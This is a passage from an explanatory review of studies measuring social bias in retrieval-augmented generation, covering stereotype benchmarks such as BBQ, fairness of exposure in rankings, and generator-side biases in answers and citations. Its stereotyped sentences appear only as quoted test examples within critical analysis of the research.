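Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested for stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), the source of the earlier example about the visitors to a lawyer's office. The answer choices for each item are one person, the other person, or "unknown". Half of the items, like that example, give too little information to answer the question, and the other half add facts that settle it.

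For items with too little information, the bias score is

(stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers × 100

A model scores 100 if it always follows the stereotype, and 0 if it always answers "unknown" or guesses equally often for and against the stereotype.

The researchers took 64,142 sentences about gender, race, age and religion from nine existing datasets and treated each sentence as a document. Each dataset pairs stereotypes with their opposites. For example, a statement that women don't know how to drive is paired with the same statement about men. The system retrieved ten sentences per question from the stereotyped set, the anti-stereotyped set or both. In one example, a boy and a girl join a maths class and the question is who performs poorly. Qwen-7B first answered that there was not enough information. When given a statement that girls are better at reading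 and boys at maths, it chose the girl.

The table shows the scores on gender questions with too little information, for seven of the 16 generators:

| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Both kinds | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen-7B Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
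| Qwen-14B Instruct | −2.4 | 4.6 | −3.1 | −8.4 |
| Qwen-72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The stereotyped set raised the scores of all 16 generators by 0.2 to 14.0 points, with an average of about 8. Ten of the increases were unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen-72B Instruct had one of the largest increases. The score of o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, rose by 7.5 points.

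It is fairer to compare the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sets, since both add ten sentences of the same kind to the prompt. Every generator's score was higher with the stereotyped set, by 4 to 28 points. This is strong evidence that the documents' content can make answers more or less biased. The proportion of stereotyped sentences in the collection matters too. When Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala reduced it from 100% to 0% in steps of 25 percentage points, Qwen-7B Instruct's score fell at every step, from 24.0 to 10.2.

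Compared with no retrieval, anti-stereotyped documents lowered the score for 13 of the 16 generators and raised it slightly for the other three. But they can also cause errors that don't show up in the score, because stereotyped and counter-stereotyped guesses cancel out. Qwen-72B Instruct's score stayed near zero with the anti-stereotyped set, although it correctly answered "unknown" only 84.1% of the time, down from 98.3% without retrieval. The documents apparently encouraged the model to guess, even though they contradict the stereotypes. If every wrong answer named one of the two people, stereotyped answers rose from about 0.6% to 8.3%, and counter-stereotyped ones from 1.1% to 7.5%.

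The documents had much less influence when the question contained the facts needed to answer it. The danger is greatest when the question omits some of those facts and a retrieved document seems to supply them.

### Retrieval methods, languages and other kinds of bias

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala compared retrieval methods using the full collection, with both kinds of sentences, and five of the generators. The average gender score was 4.4 without retrieval, 6.2 with OpenAI's embedder, 7.9 with the dense retriever Contriever and 10.0 with BM25, the keyword method. But BM25 retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%) and Contriever the largest (59%), so counting biased documents is not enough to predict how biased the answers will be. BM25's sentences share words with the question, which may lead the generator to treat them as more relevant, but the study did not test this.

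The paper's results are less clear than its conclusion that all three methods consistently amplify bias. With OpenAI's embedder, the scores of two of the five generators fell. Only GPT-3.5's score with BM25 rose by more than chance could easily explain, from 5.2 to 17.4.

Stereotyped documents also raised bias scores for gender, race, age and religion, on average across six generators. Age bias was already high without retrieval and rose by a smaller percentage than gender or race bias.

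For Chinese and Japanese, the researchers used versions of BBQ written for those languages and machine-translated the English documents. In Chinese, the stereotyped set raised the average gender score from 9.0 to 31.8, religion from 1.1 to 9.9, race from 1.8 to 8.1 and age from 15.7 to 20.8. In Japanese, gender rose from 1.5 to 11.2, but age fell slightly, from 24.6 to 23.8. The Japanese results may understate the effect. Native speakers found that 16% of the Japanese translations they checked had lost their gender pronouns, compared with 2% of the Chinese ones, and retrieval also works less well when those pronouns are missing.

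### From deliberate bias to ordinary retrieval

Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring how much bias retrieval causes in practice, because they started with an unmodified embedder and a corpus based on Wikipedia. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala used a corpus of tens of thousands of one-sentence claims about social groups, which few real systems would search.

The study's prompt is also unusual because it describes the documents as "social impressions" that may contain stereotypes and instructs the generator to concentrate on the question. An ordinary RAG prompt instructs the generator to rely on the documents, so the same sentences might have an even larger effect with one. The artificial documents and the cautious prompt push the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the study which matters more.

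The mix of documents seems largely to determine whether retrieval helps or harms. When the system searched the full collection, which includes both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the gender score rose for eight of the 16 generators and fell for the other eight. The average change was −0.2 points, compared with about +8 for the stereotyped set. To learn how retrieval affects a particular system, an operator would need to test it with that system's own documents.

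In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng retrieved five 250-word passages from either Wikipedia or C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages. With Llama-3-8B Instruct as the generator, bias fell for nine of the ten types in their main test, and the overall score dropped from 2.72 to about 2.3 with either collection. Socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5. They ran each test only once, so some of the smaller changes may be chance. They suggest that varied, ordinary text disrupts the model's stereotyped associations. Llama-3-8B Instruct is also one of the models whose gender bias rose by nine points when given stereotyped sentences.

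## Does unequal ranking carry through to the answer?

A retriever selects and ranks documents, and the generator may use some heavily and ignore others. A list split evenly between two groups can still have one group's documents at the bottom, or lead to an answer that uses only the other group's. Several teams have therefore compared a group's place in the ranking with its place in the answer. The groups in these studies are mostly the ones the documents describe, not the ones users belong to.

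### Measuring exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat exposure, the attention that documents receive, as a scarce resource that a ranking divides up. They use job seekers as an example, where a small difference in relevance can become a large difference in exposure. To calculate exposure, researchers give each position a weight that falls down the list. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, gives a common choice for position j:

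v_j = 1 / log₂(j + 1)

A group's share of exposure is the sum of its documents' weights divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the encyclopedia system returns passages on Albert Einstein, Isaac Newton, Marie Curie and Lise Meitner, in that order. The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, which add up to 2.56. The men receive 1.63 of this (64%) and the women 0.93 (36%), although each group has two passages. Other orders narrow the gap:

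| Order | Men's exposure | Women's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Man, man, woman, woman | 64% | 36% |
| Man, woman, man, woman | 59% | 41% |
| Man, woman, woman, man | 56% | 44% |

No order of these four passages gives exactly 50%. A system can still average 50% by using the last order half the time and its mirror image the other half, which is why some fair rankers choose the order partly at random.

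These weights describe human readers. A generator receives all the passages at once, so *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) gives every passage in the top-k the same weight and every other passage none. By that measure, each order in the table is perfectly fair. The better measure for a generator depends on how it uses the passages, so researchers also have to look at the answer.

### The TREC 2022 data

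Much of this research uses Wikipedia articles from the 2022 Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The track's original purpose was to help Wikipedia's editors find articles that need work, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023). Each query stands for a WikiProject, a subject area that volunteer editors maintain, and an article counts as relevant if the project's editors have tagged it. The articles also have group labels, including the gender of a biography's subject and the region an article concerns.

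For gender, the organisers set the fair share by averaging each group's existing share of the relevant articles with an equal share. If 20% of a topic's relevant biographies are about women, the target is (20 + 50)/2 = 35%. For geography, they averaged the existing shares with those of the world's population. They chose this compromise because matching the existing articles would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal shares would ignore real differences in relevance between groups. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the editors' tagging is incomplete, so an article without a tag may still be relevant.

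### Comparing the list with the answer

Avula and colleagues at Amazon used these data in *Measuring the fairness gap between retrieval and generation in RAG systems* (2025). They wrote eight question templates, such as "What factors have shaped or influenced {topic}?", and applied them to 46 topics to make 368 queries. The templates cover four kinds of task: understanding, analysing, evaluating and creating. The two retrievers were BM25, the keyword method, and a version that used BGE, a dense model, to reorder the 500 best BM25 results. Three Llama models and two Mistral models then generated answers from 8, 16 or 32 passages.

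For the retrieved list, Avula and colleagues calculated each group's exposure from its positions. For the answer, they replaced the position weights with estimates of how much each passage contributed:

1. Score each sentence of the answer by how similar it is, on average, to the other sentences. A sentence close to the main theme scores high.
2. Check with an automatic tool whether each passage supports each sentence.
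3. Add up the scores of the sentences that a passage supports. The total is the passage's weight.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the same total as the position weights.

In the encyclopedia example, suppose the answer has three sentences, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The Einstein passage supports the first two, the Curie passage supports the third, and the other passages support none. The Einstein passage has a weight of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and the Curie passage has a weight of 0.5, so women have 25% of the exposure in the answer, compared with 36% in the list.

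This method can detect uneven use of the passages, but it misses much of what the generator might add on its own. It credits a passage for any sentence the passage supports, even if the generator wrote the sentence from memory, and it drops sentences that no passage supports. If the generator adds three famous men whom the retriever never found, the method does not count them.

The unfairness score for both the list and the answer is the sum of the squared differences between each group's exposure and its target, so a score of 0 is perfectly fair. Because of the squaring, the score doesn't show which group gained, and the published results don't separate gender from geography.

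### A strong link and a persistent gap

Less fair lists led to less fair answers. With 8 passages, the regression coefficient was 0.969, so a list that scored 0.10 worse than another led to an answer that scored about 0.097 worse on average. The coefficient fell to 0.800 with 16 passages and 0.770 with 32. The answers were less fair than the lists at all three lengths, though the gap narrowed as the lists grew longer.

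These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of a line:

answer score = offset + slope × list score

The slope describes how differences between lists carry over to answers. The offset is added whatever the list looks like, so the answers can follow the lists closely and still be less fair. Avula and colleagues give an example with 8 passages and a list that scores 0.02. The answer scores about 0.030 if the list came from BM25 and 0.019 if it came from BGE. The slope is the same for both, but BM25's offset is 0.011 higher. (The BGE answer is slightly fairer than its list in this example, so the overall gap is a tendency, not a rule for every answer.)

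A slope of 0.969 therefore doesn't mean that retrieval causes 97% of the unfairness. An offset above zero doesn't show that the generator favours a group either, because a generator that ignores groups could produce one. If half of a list's eight passages are about women and the generator uses four of the eight at random, exactly two of those four will be about women only 51% of the time. Every other outcome counts as unfair, and because the score is squared, an answer that uses more passages about men doesn't cancel one that uses more about women.

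More generally, let the score be the squared distance of women's share from 50%, with all passages weighted equally. If the generator uses m of K passages at random, then on average

answer score = (1 − c) × list score + c/4, where c = (K − m) / (m(K − 1))

With K = 8 and m = 4, the slope is 0.86 and the offset is 0.036. The list strongly predicts the answer, and the answer is less fair on average unless every passage in the list concerns the same group. This invented generator shows the same pattern as the real ones without any preference. The gap would also narrow with longer lists if the generator used more passages when it received more. Reporting which group gained would help show whether the real generators have a preference, since a preference would consistently favour one group, while random selection favours neither on average.

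Other results in the study suggest that the fairness of the answers depends on more than the retriever and the fairness of its list. With 8 passages and equally fair lists, BGE led to fairer answers than BM25, so something about the passages mattered besides their groups and positions. Given the same passages, the largest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, generally produced fairer answers than the smaller ones. With 8 passages, for example, its answers scored 0.011 better than those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models may favour particular groups less, or they may draw on more of the passages.

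### Changing the ranking on purpose

Avula and colleagues mostly compared lists that differed by topic, so a topic with few articles about women could have affected the list and the answer separately. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, changed the ranking method instead and kept the generator, GPT-4o mini, the same. The documents were the first 100 words of 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from the TREC data, half about women and half about men. Four templates asked for role models, influential people or leaders in a field. For each question, an embedder found 50 candidates, and one of four methods picked five:

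- **Standard** ranks by similarity alone.
- **Stochastic** picks documents at random, with higher chances for more similar ones.
- **Forced-Exposure** aims for about the same number of women and men.
- **Representative Stochastic** tracks women's exposure as it builds the list and adjusts the chances to bring that exposure towards 50%.

Each method had 80 trials. The output share is the percentage of women among the sources the answer cited. The last column is the percentage of people in the answer whom the generator correctly cited from the documents.

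| Method | Women's exposure in the list | Women's output share | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced-Exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative Stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Tikoo concludes that bias in RAG systems is "primarily driven by retrieval rather than generation alone". The experiment does show that changing the ranking can change the answer, since women's share of the output rose from 13% to 63% with the same generator and the same kinds of question. Standard retrieval gave women an eighth of the exposure from a collection of biographies split evenly by gender, though Tikoo does not report whether the split was also even within each field.

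But the design can't show that retrieval matters more than generation, because the generator's own preferences could have almost no influence on the result. The prompt told it to name only people from the retrieved documents. There were five documents, and two of the four templates asked for five people or up to five, so a generator that followed the instructions would mostly copy the list. The study also didn't test GPT-4o mini without retrieval, which would have shown whom it names without that restriction.

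The output shares are all slightly higher than the exposure shares, which Tikoo attributes to the generator's selective use of sources. A simpler explanation is that exposure depends on position, while the output share only counts citations. If women hold the last two of five places, they are 40% of the documents but have 28% of the exposure. If they hold places two, three and four, they are 60% of the documents but have 53% of the exposure. A generator that cited every document on the list could therefore produce gaps about as large as the ones in the table.

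The sample is also hard to judge because the paper does not report how many fields the 80 trials covered, and repeating a question with the Standard method returns the same documents each time. Some test statistics in the text do not match those in the tables, but recalculating them from the published averages does not change which differences are significant.

### When the generator has a choice

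The link between ranking and answer looks much weaker when the generator doesn't have to copy. Park and colleagues tested this in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using the same nine topics in the TREC data and in RoMQA, a collection of questions with several correct answers. Each question names a man and a woman, and the generator can choose either of them, both, neither, or "insufficient information". Both people always fit, so the correct choice is always "both". A system favours men on a topic if it wrongly chooses only the man more often than only the woman.

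If ranking carried through, the system would favour whichever gender's articles reached the top five more often. It did so on five of the nine TREC topics and four of the nine RoMQA topics, about as often as expected by chance. In RoMQA, the women's articles were easier to find on eight topics, yet the system favoured men on four. However, the two rates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, so chance could decide which gender comes out ahead on some topics.

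Opposite biases on different topics can also cancel out. On RoMQA, the system favoured women on questions about human rights and men on questions about actors and filmmakers. These gaps averaged almost exactly zero across topics, although the typical topic had a gap of 1.7 points. An overall score can therefore make both the list and the answers look fairer than they are.

Park and colleagues also balanced the top five documents by gender. This reduced the average gap from 1.6 to 1.1 points on TREC but increased it from 1.7 to 1.9 on RoMQA. They suggest that on RoMQA, balancing mostly swapped documents about people other than the two candidates. On TREC, 32% of the places had gone to documents about neither a man nor a woman, so balancing may have helped partly by bringing in more biographies. Accuracy on TREC also rose, from 89.9% to 92.1%. Because a fairer ranking may not lead to a fairer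 answer, Haque and colleagues propose correcting both the ranking and the generator's output.

### Fair ranking and the quality of answers

Tikoo cites Kim and Diaz as concluding that unfairness in RAG is rooted mainly in retrieval, but their paper, presented at a conference on information retrieval theory in July 2025, makes a weaker claim about a different kind of fairness. It studies whether equally useful documents get equal exposure, whatever group they belong to. If four shoe companies have equally good product pages and the generator always reads the same two, the other two companies get no exposure.

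Kim and Diaz call a document useful if the generator answers better with that document alone than with none. To spread exposure, they fill each place in the ranking by drawing a document at random. A document's chance of being drawn is proportional to exp(s^α), where s is its similarity score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2, and α controls the randomness. With α = 1, a document with a score of 2 is only 1.1 times as likely to come first as one with a score of 1.9. With α = 4 it is about 19 times as likely, and with α = 8 it almost always ranks above the other.

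The study tested three retrievers with four generators on seven personalisation tasks, drawing 100 rankings for each query. Ranking almost entirely at random usually made the answers worse, but a little randomness rarely did. In the two tasks with detailed results, the lowest level of randomness matched or improved average answer quality in 20 of the 24 combinations of retriever, generator and task, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. One possible reason is that the usual top results include distracting documents, which random draws sometimes replace.

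Fairer rankings generally led to fairer use of sources, but Kim and Diaz write that fairness in retrieval "does not necessarily directly propagate" to the answer. When many of the ranked documents were only slightly useful, the generator relied on a few good ones, which could make the answer less fair than the ranking. The generators were small models with short prompts, and newer models may use the documents differently.

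A literature search found no exact replication. The closest follow-up, *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026), used the same four values of α and also drew 100 rankings per case, but measured fairness between demographic groups. In this study, Llama 3.1 8B read a patient's hospital discharge summary and chose the main procedure from four options, using the procedures of similar past patients as a guide.

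Retrieving five past cases with BM25 raised accuracy from 80% to 92%. Exposure by gender was very uneven, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means that each group's exposure matches its share of the records. Yet accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for women than for men. The generator received only the names of past patients' procedures, which may explain why the patients' gender mattered so little. Some of the unevenness may be appropriate, because the cases most like a woman's may be those of other women.

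Randomness reduced performance more here than in the personalisation tasks. With five cases and α = 1, the gender score improved to about 0.18, but accuracy fell to about 79%, which removed all the benefit of retrieval. With α = 4, the score was 0.20 and accuracy was about 88%, so most of the fairness gain remained and accuracy dropped by only about four points.

*Who Benefits from RAG?*, by Dehghan and McDonald, compared accuracy between groups of queries in the TREC data. The groups were based on traits such as topic popularity and article age, not demographics. Adding retrieval improved answers on average but usually widened the gaps between groups. When Gemma 2 9B wrote articles about geography, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups grew from 8.3 to 20.8 points on a measure of word overlap with the real article.

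Groups with more documents in the lists got better answers in some tests and worse answers in others, whereas they should get better answers if exposure explained these gaps. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups with poor answers before retrieval have more room to improve, even with few documents. Each correlation also compares only four groups, and four groups in random order would show a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, a third of the time.

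## What bias does the generator add to the same documents?

When two generators read the same documents and only one gives a biased answer, the retriever cannot explain the difference. One large experiment found such a difference. Other experiments found bias without any retriever, or with documents that the researchers had cleared of bias.

### Answers that change without a retriever

In September 2026, Purkayastha and colleagues tested six language models without retrieval: GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Each model answered 150 MedQA exam questions in their original form and again with each of six prefixes, which combined two sexes with three racial or ethnic groups (for example, "A 45-year-old Black male presents with"). The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons,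 or 20.3%.

All of these changes arose in the language models, since the system had no other parts, but it is much less clear how many were caused by the patient's race or sex. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would probably have changed between identical runs. The researchers ran each original question ten times but did not report how often those runs disagreed. They also did not include a neutral prefix, such as "A patient presents with".

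The most accurate models changed their answers the least. MedGemma got 87% of the questions right and had a change rate of 16%, while OpenBioLLM got 55% right and had a change rate of 59%. This would make sense if many changes came from uncertainty about the medicine. Others may have come from prefixes that contradicted the case, such as one that described a 45-year-old white man before a case about a 25-year-old woman. MedGemma changed its answer to that case for four of the six prefixes.

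The overall rate is also doubtful. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the combined rate should equal the average of the six models' published rates, which is 36%. The study is good evidence that answers can change without a retriever, but not good evidence of how often a group term causes the change.

### Documents cleared of bias

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an operator can prevent bias by checking the documents before the system uses them. They took items from BBQ, the benchmark that includes the question about the lawyer's office, and turned them into documents, each with a short story, a question and an answer. In a fair document, the story contains the facts needed to answer the question, while in an unfair one, the story lacks those facts and the answer follows the stereotype. An embedder retrieved five documents for each test question.

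Even when every document was fair, the share of biased answers rose from 21% to 32% for GPT-4o and from 21% to 34% for GPT-4o mini. The counts for 1,046 questions show how little the clearing achieved:

| Generator | Biased answers without documents | With fair documents only | With unfair documents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 220 | 330 | 360 |
| GPT-4o mini | 224 | 354 | 340 |

For GPT-4o, removing the unfair documents prevented only 30 of the 140 extra biased answers. GPT-4o mini gave slightly more biased answers with those documents removed.

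Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it answers "I do not know" less often. In an invented example, a model receives 100 questions that lack the facts needed to answer them. It answers "unknown" to 80 and guesses on the other 20, following the stereotype 12 times and going against it 8 times. If adding documents reduces the "unknown" answers to 60 and the guesses split in the same proportion, the stereotyped answers double to 24. This can happen even if the documents contain no stereotypes, because the model already favored stereotyped answers when it guessed.

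In one of the paper's examples, a news report on a banking scam includes interviews with a Jewish man and a Catholic man. When asked who the greedy scammer was, the model first answered that this was not known. After it received five documents, including one about a different scam in which a Jewish man was the victim, it named the Jewish interviewee as the scammer.

The fair documents were not neutral, however. In the published examples, every one ends by naming a person as the answer rather than "unknown". Five such documents in a row give the model a pattern to copy, which encyclopedia passages would not. Some of the stories also match stereotypes. In one, an obese student does not seem to understand the instructions for a group project, and the skinny student is more intelligent. This document still counts as fair because its answer follows from the story.

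The counts also appear to include questions that include the facts needed to answer them. The stereotyped answer is correct for some of these, so some of the extra "biased" answers may be right.

Hu and colleagues used two other tests as well. In one, the model predicts from a student's records whether the student scored high or low in reading, and the gap is the difference between the shares of girls and boys it predicts to score high. In the other, the model continues a conversation in which someone has mentioned their identity, and an automatic tool scores its reply for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives results for some of the models at each level of unfair material, where 0 means fully cleared:

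| Measure and generator | No retrieval | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| BBQ bias score, Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| BBQ bias score, Qwen3-14B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Reading gap in points, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
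| Reading gap in points, Qwen3-8B | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 27.4 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| Reading gap in points, Qwen3-14B | 1.2 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Toxicity, Mistral Nemo | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-8B | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.178 |

Every row is higher with cleared documents than with none, though Qwen3-14B's BBQ score barely moved. Beyond that point, unfair material usually made things worse, so what the documents say clearly matters too. (The paper describes the level as the unfair share of the documents. By its formula for BBQ, though, level 1.0 means as many unfair documents as fair ones.)

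The reading test is the weakest evidence that the generator adds bias, because its "fair" documents are real students' results. If the girls in the data read better than the boys, the documents contain that gap, and a model that learns from them will reproduce it.

Removing bias only from documents about the best-known categories may not prevent bias even in those categories. GPT-4o showed more racial bias when given biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though all the documents about race were fair. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* found a similar effect with stereotyped sentences about gender, race, age and religion, which raised Qwen-7B's bias score for physical appearance from 10.8 to 23.5 but left its score for sexual orientation at 5.2. These effects are hard to predict, and some may be noise. In Hu and colleagues' results for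 Qwen3-8B, the scores for several categories change in steps of 7 to 11 points, which suggests that each score is based on very few questions.

Changing the instructions to the generator reduced toxicity more than filtering the documents did. With toxic dialogues as documents, GPT-4o mini's replies had an average toxicity of 0.062. Telling the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content lowered this to 0.034 with the same collection of documents. Having another language model summarise the documents first lowered it to 0.044, and two automatic filters that removed toxic documents lowered it to only 0.051 and 0.055. Keyword search and a reranker hardly changed it, perhaps because the collection had few better documents to retrieve.

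### The same documents, different generators

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, compared seven generators. They showed each one 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as a claim that Black people never tell the truth, and asked whether it agreed. With each sentence came three documents that BM25 or Contriever had found, either on web pages or in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of stereotypes that each generator agreed with:

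| Generator | No retrieval | Web, BM25 | Web, Contriever | Wikipedia, BM25 | Wikipedia, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 15.2 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
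| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Retrieval made the three smallest models more biased, except for Mistral with BM25 and Wikipedia, and made the other four less biased. The most revealing comparison is between the two Llama 3 models, which both agreed with 5.9% of the stereotypes without documents. With the same web documents from Contriever, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 25.0% and the 70-billion-parameter model with 4.7%. Neither the retriever nor the corpus can explain this 20-point difference between the models.

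Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. They argue that small models either understand too little to judge how a document bears on fairness or rely too heavily on the document. That is plausible, but only the Llama 3 pair allows a comparison of sizes within one model generation. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, and the GLM models come from a different developer. Larger models are not always less biased, either. According to *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), earlier research on question answering without retrieval often found more stereotyping in larger models.

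The smallest model's low score without documents may also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 11% of factual questions correctly in another part of the study, so it probably did not reject 98% of the stereotypes through careful judgement. It may have learned to say no to sentences of this kind, and any three documents in the prompt could disrupt that habit. The study did not test this with documents on unrelated subjects.

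The researchers also conclude that the choice of retriever had little effect, but their figures contradict this. With Wikipedia, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of the stereotypes when BM25 retrieved the documents and 43.1% when Contriever retrieved them. Agreement was higher with Contriever in 12 of the 14 comparisons. The size of the effect depended on the generator, reaching 26 percentage points for the smallest model but no more than 3 for any of the four larger ones.

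### When a harmless document triggers a stereotype

One of the test sentences describes Betty, "obviously black", who loves the soul food at her family's cookouts. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the generator called the sentence a stereotype when it had no documents. When the retriever supplied a text on the history of soul food that drew on first-hand accounts by former slaves, the generator agreed with the sentence, explaining that soul food's cultural significance made it reasonable to assume that Betty was black.

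This text and the sentence are both about soul food, so it would be odd to call the text biased or to fault the retriever for finding it. The stereotyping error required both the text and a generator that used a fact about a group's history to draw a conclusion about one person.

The Llama 3 results show the same thing in numbers, although some of the web pages behind them may have been biased. Start with the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval, at 5.9%:

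- Changing only the generator leaves the rate at 5.9%.
- Adding only the documents lowers it to 4.7%.
- Doing both raises it to 25.0%.

Neither supplying the documents nor using the smaller model does any harm alone, so the whole increase comes from the interaction between them. Using the larger model or withholding the documents would prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues tried two repairs to the documents. FairFilter asks the generator to judge each retrieved document and drops those that might bias the answer, unless they are essential. FairFT retrains Contriever to prefer documents that make a fair answer more likely. With web pages, the percentage of stereotypes that each model agreed with was:

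| Generator | No retrieval | Contriever | With FairFilter | With FairFT (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 57.1 | 4.4 | 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 39.6 | 42.6 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 22.0 |

FairFilter worked very well for the two Llama models, partly by discarding what had been retrieved. In the soul food example, it left the generator with no documents. Filtering barely reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on factual questions, which was 21.0%, compared with 21.4% before filtering and 16.1% without retrieval. But how well a filter works depends on the model that judges the documents. Mistral became slightly more biased with FairFilter, and so did Llama 3.2 1B when BM25 searched Wikipedia (from 16.7% to 22.6%).

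Retraining the retriever helped less. It more than halved the rate for Llama 3.2 1B but lowered it by only 3 points for Llama 3 8B. In the soul food example, the retrained retriever returned an article about racial bias in crime news, and the generator then rejected the stereotype. The article had little to do with Betty's cookout, but its discussion of bias may have made the generator less likely to stereotype.

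### Crediting some authors more than others

A generator can also treat groups differently when it credits sources. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave three models lists of documents, with the answer in only one document per list. They labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, then swapped the labels without changing the text.

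All three models cited their sources more accurately when the useful document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written. With documents that people had actually written, 57.4% of Llama 3 8B's citations were correct under this labelling and 45.7% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. The documents were the same each time, so the effect must come from how the generator responds to the labels. Abolghasemi and colleagues did not test demographic groups, but they suggested using the method to study authors' gender and race.

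*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested for gender bias by giving models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, lists of candidate references with invented author names. The models preferred references by men. They also favoured whichever gender was more common in the list. In a RAG system, that second preference could magnify a skew in retrieval, because a list of references mostly by men would lead to an even larger majority of men among the cited authors.

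In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on quotations from nearly 3,000 authors. They matched Black and White male and female authors by number of Google results, so that differences in fame could not explain the outcome. They asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written but did not ask for its author. In one condition, the models also received five retrieved quotations with their authors, always including the right one.

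The table shows how often some of the models left the author out, which means naming nobody when they had no documents and failing to name the right person when they did.

| Generator | No documents: White men | No documents: Black women | Documents: White men | Documents: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.8% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
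| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

Here retrieval nearly eliminated GPT-5.1's 17-point gap, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B still had gaps of about 11 points. The right name was in the prompt every time, so these gaps probably come mostly from the generator. The other four quotations varied from case to case and could also have contributed.

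A second set of quotations compared White, Black, Latino and Asian authors. When given documents, GPT-5.1 failed to name 4.2% of White authors, 4.8% of Black authors, 7.8% of Latino authors and 12.1% of Asian authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such gap in favour of White authors. It failed to name 2.9% of them and 1.2% of Latino authors. Berman and colleagues mark White authors' advantage as significant only if it holds against all three other groups. It did for six of the 11 models, but not for GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

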